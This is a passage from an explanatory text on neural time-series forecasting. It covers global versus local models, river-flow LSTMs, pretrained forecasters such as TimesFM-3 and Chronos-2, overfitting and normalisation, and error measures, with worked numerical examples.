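A forecaster can use other series as extra inputs or as extra training examples. PatchTST forecasts each channel from that channel's past alone, but it learns one set of weights from windows of all the channels. The series in such a training set don't have to cover the same dates or belong to one multivariate record. A retailer can train one network on the sales of 50,000 products, even if the products were launched at different times.

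### Local, global and hybrid models

Let $x^{(i)}$ be the lookback window of series $i$ and $F$ the design of the model. Moretti and colleagues distinguish three ways of assigning parameters:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat{y}^{(i)} &= F(x^{(i)};\ \theta^{(i)}) && \text{local}\\
\hat{y}^{(i)} &= F(x^{(i)};\ \theta) && \text{global}\\
\hat{y}^{(i)} &= F(x^{(i)};\ \theta,\ \phi^{(i)}) && \text{hybrid}
\end{aligned}
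$$

A local model has separate parameters for each series, as when a forecaster fits an ARIMA model to each product. A global model uses one set of parameters, $\theta$, for all series. A hybrid shares most parameters and adds a few, $\phi^{(i)}$, for each series. Smyl's winning entry in the M4 competition is a hybrid with a shared LSTM and 14 parameters for each monthly series.

Papers often don't say whether their model is global, local or a hybrid. Moretti and colleagues had to read TimeMixer's code to find that it fits separate normalisation parameters for each series. DeepAR is otherwise a global model, but it can take a one-hot vector identifying the series as input. Each position in that vector has weights that apply to only one series, so this also makes the model a hybrid.

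A global model can forecast a series that was not in its training set, such as sales of a product launched last month. A local model must first be fitted to that series, and a hybrid needs values of $\phi^{(i)}$ for it.

### Why the series need not be alike

It seems obvious that one set of parameters can only suit series that behave alike. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that this is wrong. Their argument is short:

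1. A local method is a procedure that takes a series, fits parameters to it and returns a forecast.
2. Given the same series twice, the procedure returns the same forecast twice.
3. The forecast is therefore a function $g$ of the series and nothing else.
4. A global model that computes $g$ gives every series exactly the forecast that its own local model would have given.

A local forecasting method uses only the series itself, so it must give two identical series the same forecast. The argument fails for regression in general, where two examples can have identical inputs and different correct answers.

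The catch is that $g$ may need the whole series. Suppose one series shrinks by 10% at every step, another shrinks by half, and both now stand at 10. The next values are 9 and 5. A global model with a lookback of one step has to give both series the same forecast. With a lookback of two steps, its inputs are (11.1, 10) and (20, 10), and the rule

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \frac{y_t^2}{y_{t-1}}$$

is correct for both. The linear rule $1.4\,y_t - 0.45\,y_{t-1}$ also works for these two series, but it fails on a third that shrinks at a different rate, whereas the ratio works for any rate. A global model may thus need a longer lookback than a local one, and often a nonlinear function as well. If the values are noisy, two of them are not enough to estimate the rate.

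The proof shows that a suitable function exists. It does not show that gradient descent will find it.

### Parameters per series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman also explain why a global model can afford to be complicated. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and the error always lies between 0 and 1. If the method chooses from $M$ possible models, then with probability $1-\delta$ the expected error on new data satisfies

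$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

A parameter stored in 64 bits can take $2^{64}$ values, so $\log M$ is about 44 times the number of parameters. Local models with $p$ parameters each have $pK$ parameters in total across $K$ series. The $K$ cancels in the bound, so adding series does not tighten it. A global model's parameter count stays the same as series are added, so its bound keeps improving.

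For 617 series of 100 observations each, the square root is 0.82 with three parameters per series and 0.09 with 25 parameters for the whole collection. By this measure, the 617 small models are as complex as one global model with 1,851 parameters. These are worst-case limits, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The comparison also assumes both approaches fit the training data equally well.

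Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear regression with 25 lags to all 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition. The regression beat automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing fitted to each series separately. It has 0.04 parameters per series, compared with about 2.6 for ARIMA.

Extending the lookback from 12 lags to 13 cut the error by almost 30%. One likely reason is that the network needs 13 lags to forecast next month's value as this month's value plus the change between the same two months a year earlier.

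Two further experiments help explain why global models do well. Local models fitted the training data better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, so their weakness was overfitting. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also divided the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate regression to each, which lowered the error. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the gain must have come from having ten times as many parameters.

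Pooling did not always beat fitting each series separately. On 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, the linear global model was less accurate than the local methods, and a small neural network only came close to them. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, the shortest series limited the lookback to 12 steps. The local methods were more accurate until the network also received features such as each series' sampling frequency.

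### What simulated series show

Nobody knows how alike the series in a real collection are, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, generated series from known rules. The simplest rule was an autoregression in which each value depends linearly on the previous three. They repeated each experiment on 100 or 1,000 simulated datasets. The errors are percentages of the average size of the forecast and the actual value, and are comparable only within a column.

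| Model | 100 series of 18 values, same coefficients | 100 series of 180 values, same coefficients | 100 series of 180 values, different coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear, 3 lags | 19.5 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Local linear, 10 lags | 32.9 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Global linear, 3 lags | 17.7 | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| Global linear, 10 lags | – | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| Global LSTM, 3 lags | 18.1 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
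| Global LSTM, 10 lags | – | 21.2 | 20.9 |

When each series had only 18 values, the global models did better than even a local model of exactly the right form, because 18 values are too few to estimate its coefficients. With 180 values, global and local models did about equally well if all series had the same coefficients. When each series had its own coefficients, the local models did better.

In that last case, a longer lookback helped the LSTM but not the global linear model. This fits the shrinking-series example. Ten past values help identify which coefficients a series follows, but a linear model applies the same weights whatever those values are.

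The same 1,800 values can also form one long series. Cutting that series into 100 pieces barely changed the LSTM's error, which rose from 18.0 to 18.1, but it raised the local three-lag model's error from 17.5 to 19.5.

Nonlinear global models did better on series that followed nonlinear rules. One of these rules switches between two linear formulas when the series crosses a threshold. On 100 such series of 240 values each, all with different coefficients, boosted trees had an error of 25.8 and the LSTM 25.9. Local models of the correct threshold form had the highest error, 29.1. The LSTM was much slower than the trees, taking about three hours on one dataset of threshold series, compared with ten seconds.

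Hewamalage and colleagues also mixed series from four versions of a chaotic rule and told the models which version produced each series. This label reduced the LSTM's error from 38.3 to 36.7 but left the global linear model's error at 38.9. A label can only move a linear model's forecast up or down, but it can change how an LSTM uses past values.

### One network for 531 rivers

River flow is a good real-world test of training one network on many series, because hydrologists have long built a separate model for each basin, the land that drains to one gauge. Traditional models describe a basin's soil, snow and groundwater with equations, and hydrologists tune the coefficients to that basin's own record. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) notes that such models perform much worse when one calibration has to serve many basins.

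Most of the LSTM studies use CAMELS, a public collection of daily flow and weather records from US basins, and usually the same 531 of them. The networks estimate a day's flow from the weather up to and including that day, without past flow as an input. To forecast ahead, a hydrologist would have to supply a weather forecast. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

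A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the basin's average flow $\bar{y}$ scores 0.

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, compared LSTMs trained on single basins with a larger LSTM trained on all 531 basins together. For each basin, they tuned the single-basin network's size, learning rate and other settings on that basin's validation years and trained ten copies. They also trained ten copies of the shared network. Every network had about nine years of training data per basin and was tested on ten other years. The shared network scored higher overall, whereas two traditional models did better when tuned to single basins.

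Part of the explanation is a ceiling on what an LSTM can predict. Its hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, and here a linear layer turns them into the flow estimate:

$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_i w_i h_{i,t} < b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

A network trained on one basin needs weights only large enough for the floods in its own record, and those weights set a ceiling on the flows it can predict. In the test years, 6,346 of nearly two million daily flows exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin networks, while only 10 exceeded the ceiling of the shared network, which had also trained on wetter basins. The 6,346 flows include the floods that matter most. A different output layer could remove the ceiling, so this part of the shared network's advantage is specific to this design.

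Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, measured how the benefit grows with the amount of data. They trained a variant of the LSTM on random sets of basins and tested it on the same basins in other years. The median scores were:

| Basins | 3 training years | 6 training years | 9 training years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 26 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
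| 53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 265 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 531 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Data from other basins can make up for a short record, but more data is needed in total. Three years from 531 basins gave the same median as nine years from 53, although the larger set contains more than three times as much data. The LSTM's best lookback also grew, from 10 days with the least data to 365 with the most, much as Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument predicts. With three years of data, boosted trees gained less from extra basins than the LSTM did, with their median rising from 0.41 to 0.57. With six or nine years, they gained about as much as the LSTM but remained less accurate, and their best lookback never exceeded 30 days.

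The shared network also needs inputs that describe the basin. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, an LSTM given only weather had a median score of 0.59, and adding fixed attributes such as soil, slope and forest cover raised it to 0.73. Two basins can have the same weather but different flows because one has sandy soil and the other clay, and a network cannot distinguish them without the attributes. The proof that global models can match local ones therefore does not cover the weather-only version.

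More weather data helped as well. According to *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), the best published result on the 531 basins is a median of 0.821, from ten averaged LSTMs that used three weather datasets at once. A traditional model calibrated on the same data reached 0.705.

Kratzert and colleagues use "never" in their title mostly to challenge a common practice, since 122 of the 150 papers they surveyed on LSTMs for river flow had trained on individual basins. The word is a little too strong as a rule about accuracy, because the shared network was not the best in every basin. However, they found no reliable way to predict where a more specialised network would do better, and even grouping the basins by climate and terrain gave lower average scores than training on all 531. Their experiment does not cover a gauge with fifty years of records, but with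 about a decade of data, a forecaster has little reason to start by training on one river.

### How a pretrained forecaster works

Pretrained forecasters are global models that can forecast new series zero-shot, meaning without training on them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's function $g$ describes well what such a network has to learn. A local method fits parameters to a series and then forecasts, whereas the pretrained network has to do the equivalent of both in one calculation, using the lookback in place of the training data.

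Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe the version that Google released in August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and trained on more than a trillion time points, or about 3,000 per parameter. Suppose it has 1,024 hours of data on ten series and a horizon of 96 hours. It forecasts as follows:

1. It normalises each series separately to remove differences in scale.
2. It cuts each series into patches of 32 steps, which gives 32 patches per series, and a small network turns each patch into a token. For a covariate known in advance, such as planned promotions, the token also contains the patches that follow.
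3. It adds three more patches per series for the horizon. These are blank for the targets and for covariates known only in the past, but contain the real values of covariates known in advance.
4. An attention layer works along time. Each token draws on earlier tokens of its own series but not on later ones.
5. Another attention layer works across series and combines the tokens that cover the same 32 hours. The two kinds of layer alternate several times.
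6. For every hour of the horizon and every target, the network produces nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Alternating the two kinds of attention reduces computation. With 35 tokens in each of ten series, attention along time needs at most $10 \times 35^2 = 12{,}250$ scores and attention across series needs $35 \times 10^2 = 3{,}500$. Comparing all 350 tokens with each other would take 122,500.

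Earlier versions of TimesFM made recursive forecasts, one patch at a time. TimesFM-3 is faster because it fills in all the blank patches in one pass.

To learn quantiles, a network needs a loss that weights forecasts that are too low differently from forecasts that are too high. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the size of the error when the forecast is too low and 0.1 times the size of the error when it is too high. The average loss is lowest when the actual value falls below the forecast 90% of the time.

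Unlike DeepAR's sampled futures, separate quantiles for each hour cannot give the distribution of a daily total. A set of quantiles that stops at the 90th percentile also gives a grid operator no direct estimate of a peak that occurs once in a hundred days.

### TiRex and Chronos-2

TiRex, which the Austrian company NXAI released in 2025, is much smaller, with 35 million parameters. It also works with patches, but its recurrent sLSTM layers process them in order, so computation grows linearly with the lookback rather than quadratically. It forecasts each series only from that series' own past.

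Amazon's Chronos-2, also from 2025, has 120 million parameters and is closer in design to TimesFM-3. It alternates attention along time with attention across a group of series. The user chooses the group, which can be the channels of one record, a target with its covariates, or several similar series. The model predicts 21 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so it covers rare peaks better.

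### What synthetic series add

Real collections contain few records in which one series clearly drives another, as the Granger tests on the Monash archive showed. Developers therefore also train on series that they make up. A common recipe draws a random trend, some random cycles and noise, and combines them. For example, an artificial hourly series with a daily and a weekly cycle could be

$$y_t = 0.01\,t + 4\sin\frac{2\pi t}{24} + 2\sin\frac{2\pi t}{168} + \varepsilon_t$$

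A second series, $z_t = 0.7\,y_{t-8} + \eta_t$ with its own noise $\eta_t$, then follows the first with a delay of eight hours. A developer can produce millions of such pairs with different delays and strengths. Synthetic series also reduce the risk that test data end up in the training collection. But they contain only the kinds of pattern that someone thought to include.

Amazon's team linked separate series by mixing or delaying them, to teach Chronos-2 how channels can depend on each other. This may be why Chronos-2 was the only one of five pretrained forecasters to make good use of a delayed copy in the test by Choi, Jang and colleagues. TimesFM-3 failed that test, although in principle its attention along time can carry an earlier value forward within the leading series, and its attention across series can then bring that value to the target. The failure is therefore more likely due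 to its training than its architecture.

### Google's results for TimesFM-3

Jain and Sen compared TimesFM-3 with other pretrained forecasters, including Chronos-2 and the newer Toto 2.0 family, on the public collections GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and Time. TimesFM-3 had the best average rank on all three, for both single-value and quantile forecasts. It matched or beat the other models even when it forecast each target from only that target's past. Adding the other channels and the covariates improved its rank further.

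The developer ran these tests itself, and an average rank does not show how large the differences are. A model that beats its closest rival by 0.1% on every task has the same rank as one that beats it by 30%. The comparison also adds other channels and covariates at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Shchur and colleagues did separate them for Chronos-2.

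## Overfitting, changing data and other training failures

TimesFM-3 was trained on more than a trillion time points. A forecaster who trains a network from scratch may have only one record, such as 360 days of hourly electricity demand, which contains 8,640 values. With a lookback of 336 hours and a horizon of 96, this record gives 8,209 training windows, but they overlap heavily. Each window covers 432 hours and shares 431 of them with the next, and only 20 windows fit into the record without overlapping.

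The record is worth somewhere between 20 and 8,209 independent examples, depending on how long the effects of the past last. Suppose each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus noise, so that $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values. The usual estimate of the effective sample size is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, calculate that 4,096 values are equivalent to about 2,731 independent ones at $\rho = 0.2$ but only 455 at $\rho = 0.8$. They also calculate that with $\rho = 0.8$ and a lookback of 32, windows must be about 78 steps apart to be nearly independent, so a set of 18,000 windows contains only about 230 nearly independent ones.

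The formula measures how precisely the data determine the average of the series, but a forecasting rule can be easier to learn than the average. In this simple series, every step brings new noise and so helps to estimate $\rho$. Gahtan and Bronstein trained TCNs on series with the same effective size of 2,000 and found a smaller gap between test and training error at $\rho = 0.8$ (0.018) than at $\rho = 0.2$ (0.074). This is probably because the strongly dependent series had 18,000 values and the other only 3,000, though they conclude that strong dependence can help a network generalise. Both gaps are probably too small, because they used the test loss to decide when to stop training. The number of windows still greatly overstates the information, since neighbouring windows for a 96-step forecast share 95 of their 96 targets.

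### How a network memorises a record

A network overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. The last layer of PatchTST in the earlier example had 516,192 weights, while the 8,209 windows contain only 8,304 different target values. Suppose a power cut lowered demand for one hour in March. That hour is a target in 96 windows, so the network trains on it 96 times in every pass through the data, with inputs that largely overlap. It can lower its training loss by linking the power cut to a chance feature of the preceding days.

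Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, calculates the expected squared error of a network that has completely memorised its training data. Suppose the best possible forecast is the last value, and the outcome differs from it by noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Given a new window, the network predicts whatever followed the most similar training window. Its forecast therefore contains noise from the training example, which is independent of the noise in the actual outcome. The two variances add up, so the expected squared error is at least $2\sigma^2$, twice that of repeating the last value.

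In a test on the euro-dollar exchange rate, Andreoletti trained PatchTST on 811 windows. PatchTST's squared error was 1.71 times that of a one-parameter model that multiplies the last value by a constant, and it did worse than that model on about 92% of the test windows.

The usual way to detect overfitting is to plot the training and validation losses after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

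| Training loss | Validation loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls, then rises | The network has begun to memorise noise |
| Stays high | Stays high | The network is too small, the learning rate is wrong, or the series is unpredictable |
| Falls | Levels off well above the training loss | Overfitting, or a validation period that is harder to forecast |

In *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) saw the first pattern when they trained Autoformer, an early Transformer for forecasting, on the weather data. Crossformer's best run on the same data lasted only one epoch.

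Researchers disagree about what a lasting gap between the training and validation curves means. Xu and colleagues call it underfitting, whereas *Applied Machine Learning Methods with Long-Short Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as overfitting in an LSTM that forecasts temperature. The gap alone isn't evidence enough for either reading, because the weather may have been harder to forecast in the validation period. A seasonal naive forecast is a useful check because it can't overfit. If its error is also 40% higher in the validation period than in the training period, the difference between the periods is enough to explain a 40% gap in the network's curves.

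### What the remedies can and cannot do

Early stopping keeps the parameters from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Training ends once that loss has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a study of cloud cover, reports that early stopping makes the choice of architecture matter less.

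As long as the validation loss is falling, a network is still improving on data it has not trained on, even if the training and validation loss curves have separated. *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026), which forecasts readings from a telescope, recommends stopping the training of a feed-forward network at epoch 112 of 500, where the curves began to diverge. This may be too early, since the validation loss kept falling after that.

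The validation loss is also noisy. A tenth of the 8,640 hours is 864 hours, or only nine separate 96-hour horizons, so one odd week can determine which epoch looks best. The choice of validation metric matters too. In classification experiments, which may not carry over to forecasting, *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that the final evaluation metric usually worked well for choosing among saved networks after training, but the loss used in training was often better for deciding when to stop.

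Dropout sets a random share of the hidden values to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. The network then cannot rely on one combination of units, which makes it harder to memorise single training windows. In a recurrent network, dropout can also erase information carried over from earlier time steps. If every time step erased a random tenth of an LSTM's cell state, almost none of the original state would remain after a week of hourly steps. Forecasters therefore often apply dropout between layers but not to the state passed from one time step to the next.

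Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero, whether that weight fits noise or copies yesterday's value. Its effect therefore depends partly on what the model forecasts when its weights are zero. A plain linear model then forecasts a constant, while NLinear with its weights and constant terms at zero gives the naive forecast, which is a much better starting point for most series.

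A smaller model is less able to fit noise, but it can also miss real patterns. The exchange-rate data had few such patterns, and in preliminary runs a larger PatchTST trailed the one-parameter model by even more than the smaller version did.

Adding more series can help more than any of these, as the river-flow experiments showed. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that networks did poorly in early forecasting competitions partly because single series were too short, or had changed so much that even long ones held little relevant data. But extra series help less with conditions that all the series share. A year of data from 321 customers covers only one winter, and if that winter was mild, all the series will be misleading in the same way.

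Averaging the forecasts of networks trained from different random initial weights removes some of the error due to those weights. Suppose three networks forecast 98, 104 and 107, and the actual value is 100. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 49, which average 23. The average forecast is 103, with a squared error of 9. The difference of 14 equals the variance of the three forecasts around their average, so averaging helps more when the forecasts differ more. It does not remove error from noise that all the networks learned from the same training data.

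### Which period to validate on

Early stopping and the choice between models both depend on the validation period, which is usually the latest stretch of data before the test period. If the series is changing, that stretch resembles the future more closely than earlier data does, but it is also a small sample and may be unusual.

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) studied this trade-off with simple regressions. The procedure trains each candidate model on five consecutive periods, validates it on the next one, and repeats this along the whole record. Baranovski compared weighting all the validation results equally, using only the latest, and halving a result's weight for every five periods of age.

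One test used fifty years of US earnings data to choose the one characteristic that best predicts a worker's wage. The best predictor was sex until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers per year, using only the latest year's result detected the change first, while the gradual weights took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, a single year's result was too noisy, and relying on it caused three to four times as much extra error as the gradual weights did.

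Equal weights were best on sixteen years of flight delays when there were 250 or more flights per month. Departure hour was usually the best predictor, and when another predictor did better, it rarely did so for more than a month or two. The latest month was therefore a poor guide, even when Baranovski scored the models on every flight in it. The gradual weights were never the worst of the three on either dataset.

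These were least-squares models with one predictor and independent samples, so the figures do not apply to neural networks, though the reasoning does. Validating on the latest period alone makes sense if changes in the data persist and the period contains many independent examples. A month of readings from one electricity meter contains few independent examples, so validating on several periods spread over the year is safer.

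A forecaster must also decide whether to retrain on the validation period after choosing the settings. Retraining gives the network the most recent data but leaves no validation data for checking the new run. In *Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme (2024) tried both approaches on 20 datasets. They trained 4,860 configurations of NLinear and deeper feed-forward networks on each dataset, with three random starts for every combination of settings.

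Retraining gave a lower error than the published one on ten datasets, a higher error on nine and the same error on one. Most differences were small, but on the yearly series from the M3 competition, the MASE rose from 4.2 to 35.6. The MASE divides the forecast error by the past error of a seasonal naive forecast. Its standard deviation across the random starts was 33, so at least one retrained network must have failed badly. Training several copies and comparing their forecasts before using them can help catch such failures.

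### A lookback left at its default

Madhusudhanan and colleagues tried lookbacks of 2, 7, 24, 100 and 300 steps on every dataset. Longer horizons generally needed longer lookbacks, and hourly and daily data needed longer ones than quarterly and yearly data. The lookback, the learning rate and the size of the layer that produces the forecast distribution were among the settings that affected accuracy most. They also varied weight decay but do not list it among the important settings.

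Many papers use one lookback for all datasets, and Abdelmalak and colleagues found that this can change which network performs best. A lookback that is too short doesn't cover the full seasonal cycle, while one that is too long adds weights to the network and leaves fewer separate examples. With a horizon of 96, the 8,640-hour record holds 45 non-overlapping windows at a lookback of 96 but only 10 at a lookback of 720. For hourly data with daily and weekly cycles, sensible candidates include 24, 48, 168 and 336 hours. The comparison should use the same forecast dates for every candidate, because a longer lookback otherwise drops the earliest dates from the validation set.

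### When the level or spread changes

If a city grows and its demand rises from about 500 to 700 megawatts, a network trained on the earlier years receives inputs unlike any it has learned from. Scaling all the data by one mean and one standard deviation does not help, because the new values still lie outside the old range. (Those statistics must come from the training period, or they leak information about the test period.)

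Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Taesung Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead scales each lookback window by its own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. After the network $f$ has made its forecast, RevIN reverses the scaling:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x\,\frac{f(\tilde{x})-\beta}{\alpha} + \mu_x$$

The network learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the same for all windows. The example below uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for two windows from a power station with a capacity of 100 megawatts.

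| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback | 40, 40, 50, 60, 60 | 80, 80, 90, 100, 100 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 50 and 10 | 90 and 10 |
| Network input | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network output for the next step | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecast | 50 + 1.5 × 10 = **65** | 90 + 1.5 × 10 = **105** |

The network can apply what it learned at one level to any other, which is the purpose of the method. But because the two inputs are identical, nothing in them shows that the station in window B is already at full capacity, and the network forecasts an impossible 105 megawatts. RevIN removes the absolute level and spread from the input even when they help to predict future values. A forecaster can pass the mean and standard deviation to the network as extra inputs, but these may then fall outside the range seen in training, which is the problem RevIN was meant to solve.

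Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested the parts of RevIN separately on PatchTST. The table gives squared errors for customers or sensors not in the training set, with a lookback of 168 and a horizon of 24. Errors can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | One scale for all data | RevIN | RevIN without $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Same, with the loss in normalised units |
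|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

RevIN's learned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made no difference. Calculating the training loss before reversing the scaling helped on the electricity data, probably because large customers otherwise dominate the loss. Much of RevIN's gain on that dataset comes from differences between customers rather than changes over time. For customers who were in the training set, RevIN reduced the error only from 20.56 to 8.52. On the traffic data, where levels differ little between sensors or periods, RevIN made the forecasts worse.

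RevIN also fails on nearly constant windows, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a small change into a very large one. Berthelier and colleagues removed entirely constant windows. No scaling method helps when the same pattern starts to lead to a different outcome, for example after a new tariff encourages customers to charge their cars at night.

A sudden jump causes another difficulty. If demand jumps from 100 to 150 and stays there, the mean of a 336-hour lookback is only 103.6 a day later, so a network that works with the mean subtracted has to produce almost the whole jump itself. *L-Drive* (2026) argues that direct forecasts respond late to such changes because old data leave the lookback only gradually. But the delay is avoidable, since the naive forecast can also be written as a direct forecast and it adjusts after one step. NLinear, which subtracts the last value instead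 of the mean, also starts from 150.

### Copying the last value

A network can learn to do little more than repeat the last observed value. When plotted, its one-step forecasts look right but lag the series by one step, as naive forecasts do. This happens easily because the last value is often the best single predictor, so weighting it heavily lowers the loss quickly.

Kosma, Nikolentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past*, propose a test that compares each forecast with the actual value and with the value one step earlier. They diagnose copying if the forecasts are closer to the earlier values:

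$$\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2 > \sum_t (y_{t-1}-\hat{y}_t)^2$$

Suppose the actual values are 20, 26, 23 and 29, and a network forecasts the last three as 20.5, 26.5 and 22.5. The mean squared error of these forecasts is 28.25 against the actual values, but only 0.25 against the previous values. The naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, has a mean squared error of 27, slightly lower than the network's.

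LSTMs, TCNs and Transformers all failed the test on five real datasets, but good forecasts can fail it too. Suppose a series has a variance of 1 and each value is $\rho$ times the last plus noise. The best possible forecast is then $\rho y_{t-1}$. Its mean squared error is $1-\rho^2$, and its mean squared distance from the previous value is $(1-\rho)^2$. Whenever $\rho$ is positive, the error is larger than the distance, so the forecast fails the test. At $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 0.75 and the distance is 0.25.

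The test therefore needs a comparison with the naive forecast. On air pollution data from Beijing, the LSTM's forecasts were much closer to the previous value (an error of 0.080, in thousandths) than to the actual one (0.421). But the naive forecast's error was higher, at 0.489, so the LSTM had learned something. The TCN's error was 0.506, worse than the naive forecast's, so it had learned nothing useful. Another good check is to correlate the predicted changes, $\hat{y}_t - y_{t-1}$, with the actual changes, $y_t - y_{t-1}$. If the correlation is close to zero, the network adds nothing to the last value.

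As a remedy, Kosma and colleagues add a penalty to the squared error:

$$\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \big[(y_t-y_{t-1})(y_t-\hat{y}_t)\big]^2$$

The two sums combine into $\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2\,[1+\lambda(y_t-y_{t-1})^2]$, so the penalty gives more weight to errors at steps where the series moved a lot. It raised the LSTM's accuracy in predicting the direction of change in electricity use from 28% to 44%. But the squared error rose eightfold, from 3.6 to 29.0, far above the naive forecast's 5.1. The paper's introduction describes the average increase in error as slight, but the increase in this case was large. Changing the loss cannot add information about the next value that the past values don't contain.

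### Flat forecasts

Sometimes a forecast for the whole horizon is almost a straight line. This may be correct, even if it looks like the output of a broken network. Training on squared error pushes the forecast towards the average of all possible futures. If a price is as likely to rise as to fall, that average is a flat line at today's price.

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found that pretrained networks produced nearly flat forecasts of the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. The problem largely disappeared when the networks forecast the same stocks' trading volume instead. The networks could therefore produce forecasts that varied, and their return forecasts were flat because returns are less predictable than volume.

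They also give a way to check how much a forecast should move. Let $s$ be the factor by which multiplying the forecasts gives the lowest squared error, with the means of both series removed. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(s\hat{y})}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = |\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y},y)|$$

Suppose the standard deviation of the forecasts is a tenth of that of the actual values. If the forecasts' correlation with the actual values is 0.1, this is the right amount of variation to minimize squared error. If the correlation is 0.6, the forecasts are much too flat, and multiplying their deviations from the mean by six would lower the squared error. The future can be uncertain even when the forecast is flat, and a probabilistic forecast can show this as a wide range around the same flat line.

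An investor may care more about which stocks will do best than about the size of each return. Wan and colleagues therefore propose Calibrank, a loss that combines squared error with the correlation between forecast and actual returns across stocks at each hour. Training with it nearly tripled that correlation and produced forecasts that varied about as much as the actual returns. By the paper's formula, however, forecasts that vary this much are too large unless the correlation is close to 1. They may be useful for ranking stocks, but they need to be shrunk before they are used as estimates of returns.

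## Measuring forecast error

Whether a forecast counts as good depends on how its error is measured, as with the Calibrank stock forecasts. This is true even of very simple series.

### Absolute and squared errors

The two most common measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE). Over $n$ forecasts,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |y_t-\hat{y}_t|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$$

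If four forecasts miss by 1, 3, 2 and 2 units, the MAE is 2 and the MSE is 4.5. If all four missed by 2, the MAE would still be 2 but the MSE would be 4, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Many papers report the square root of the MSE, called the RMSE, which has the same units as the data.

All of these measures depend on the scale of the series. An MAE of 10 is good for a product that sells 1,000 units a day and poor for one that sells a single unit. When errors are averaged over many products, the bestsellers largely determine the result. A retailer may want that, but averaging errors in megawatts with errors in degrees produces a meaningless number.

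Absolute and squared error also favour different forecasts. Suppose demand is 0 on nine days in ten and 10 on the tenth, and nothing shows in advance which day that will be. The table compares three constant forecasts:

| Forecast | MAE | MSE | Mean percentage error, leaving out days with no demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.0** | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.8 | **9** | 90% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90 | **0%** |

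The best forecast is the median (0) under absolute error and the mean (1) under squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues report that some software skips the zeros when it calculates percentage errors, as in the last column. For products that sell only now and then, they recommend squared error, since a shop that minimises absolute error may never stock the product.

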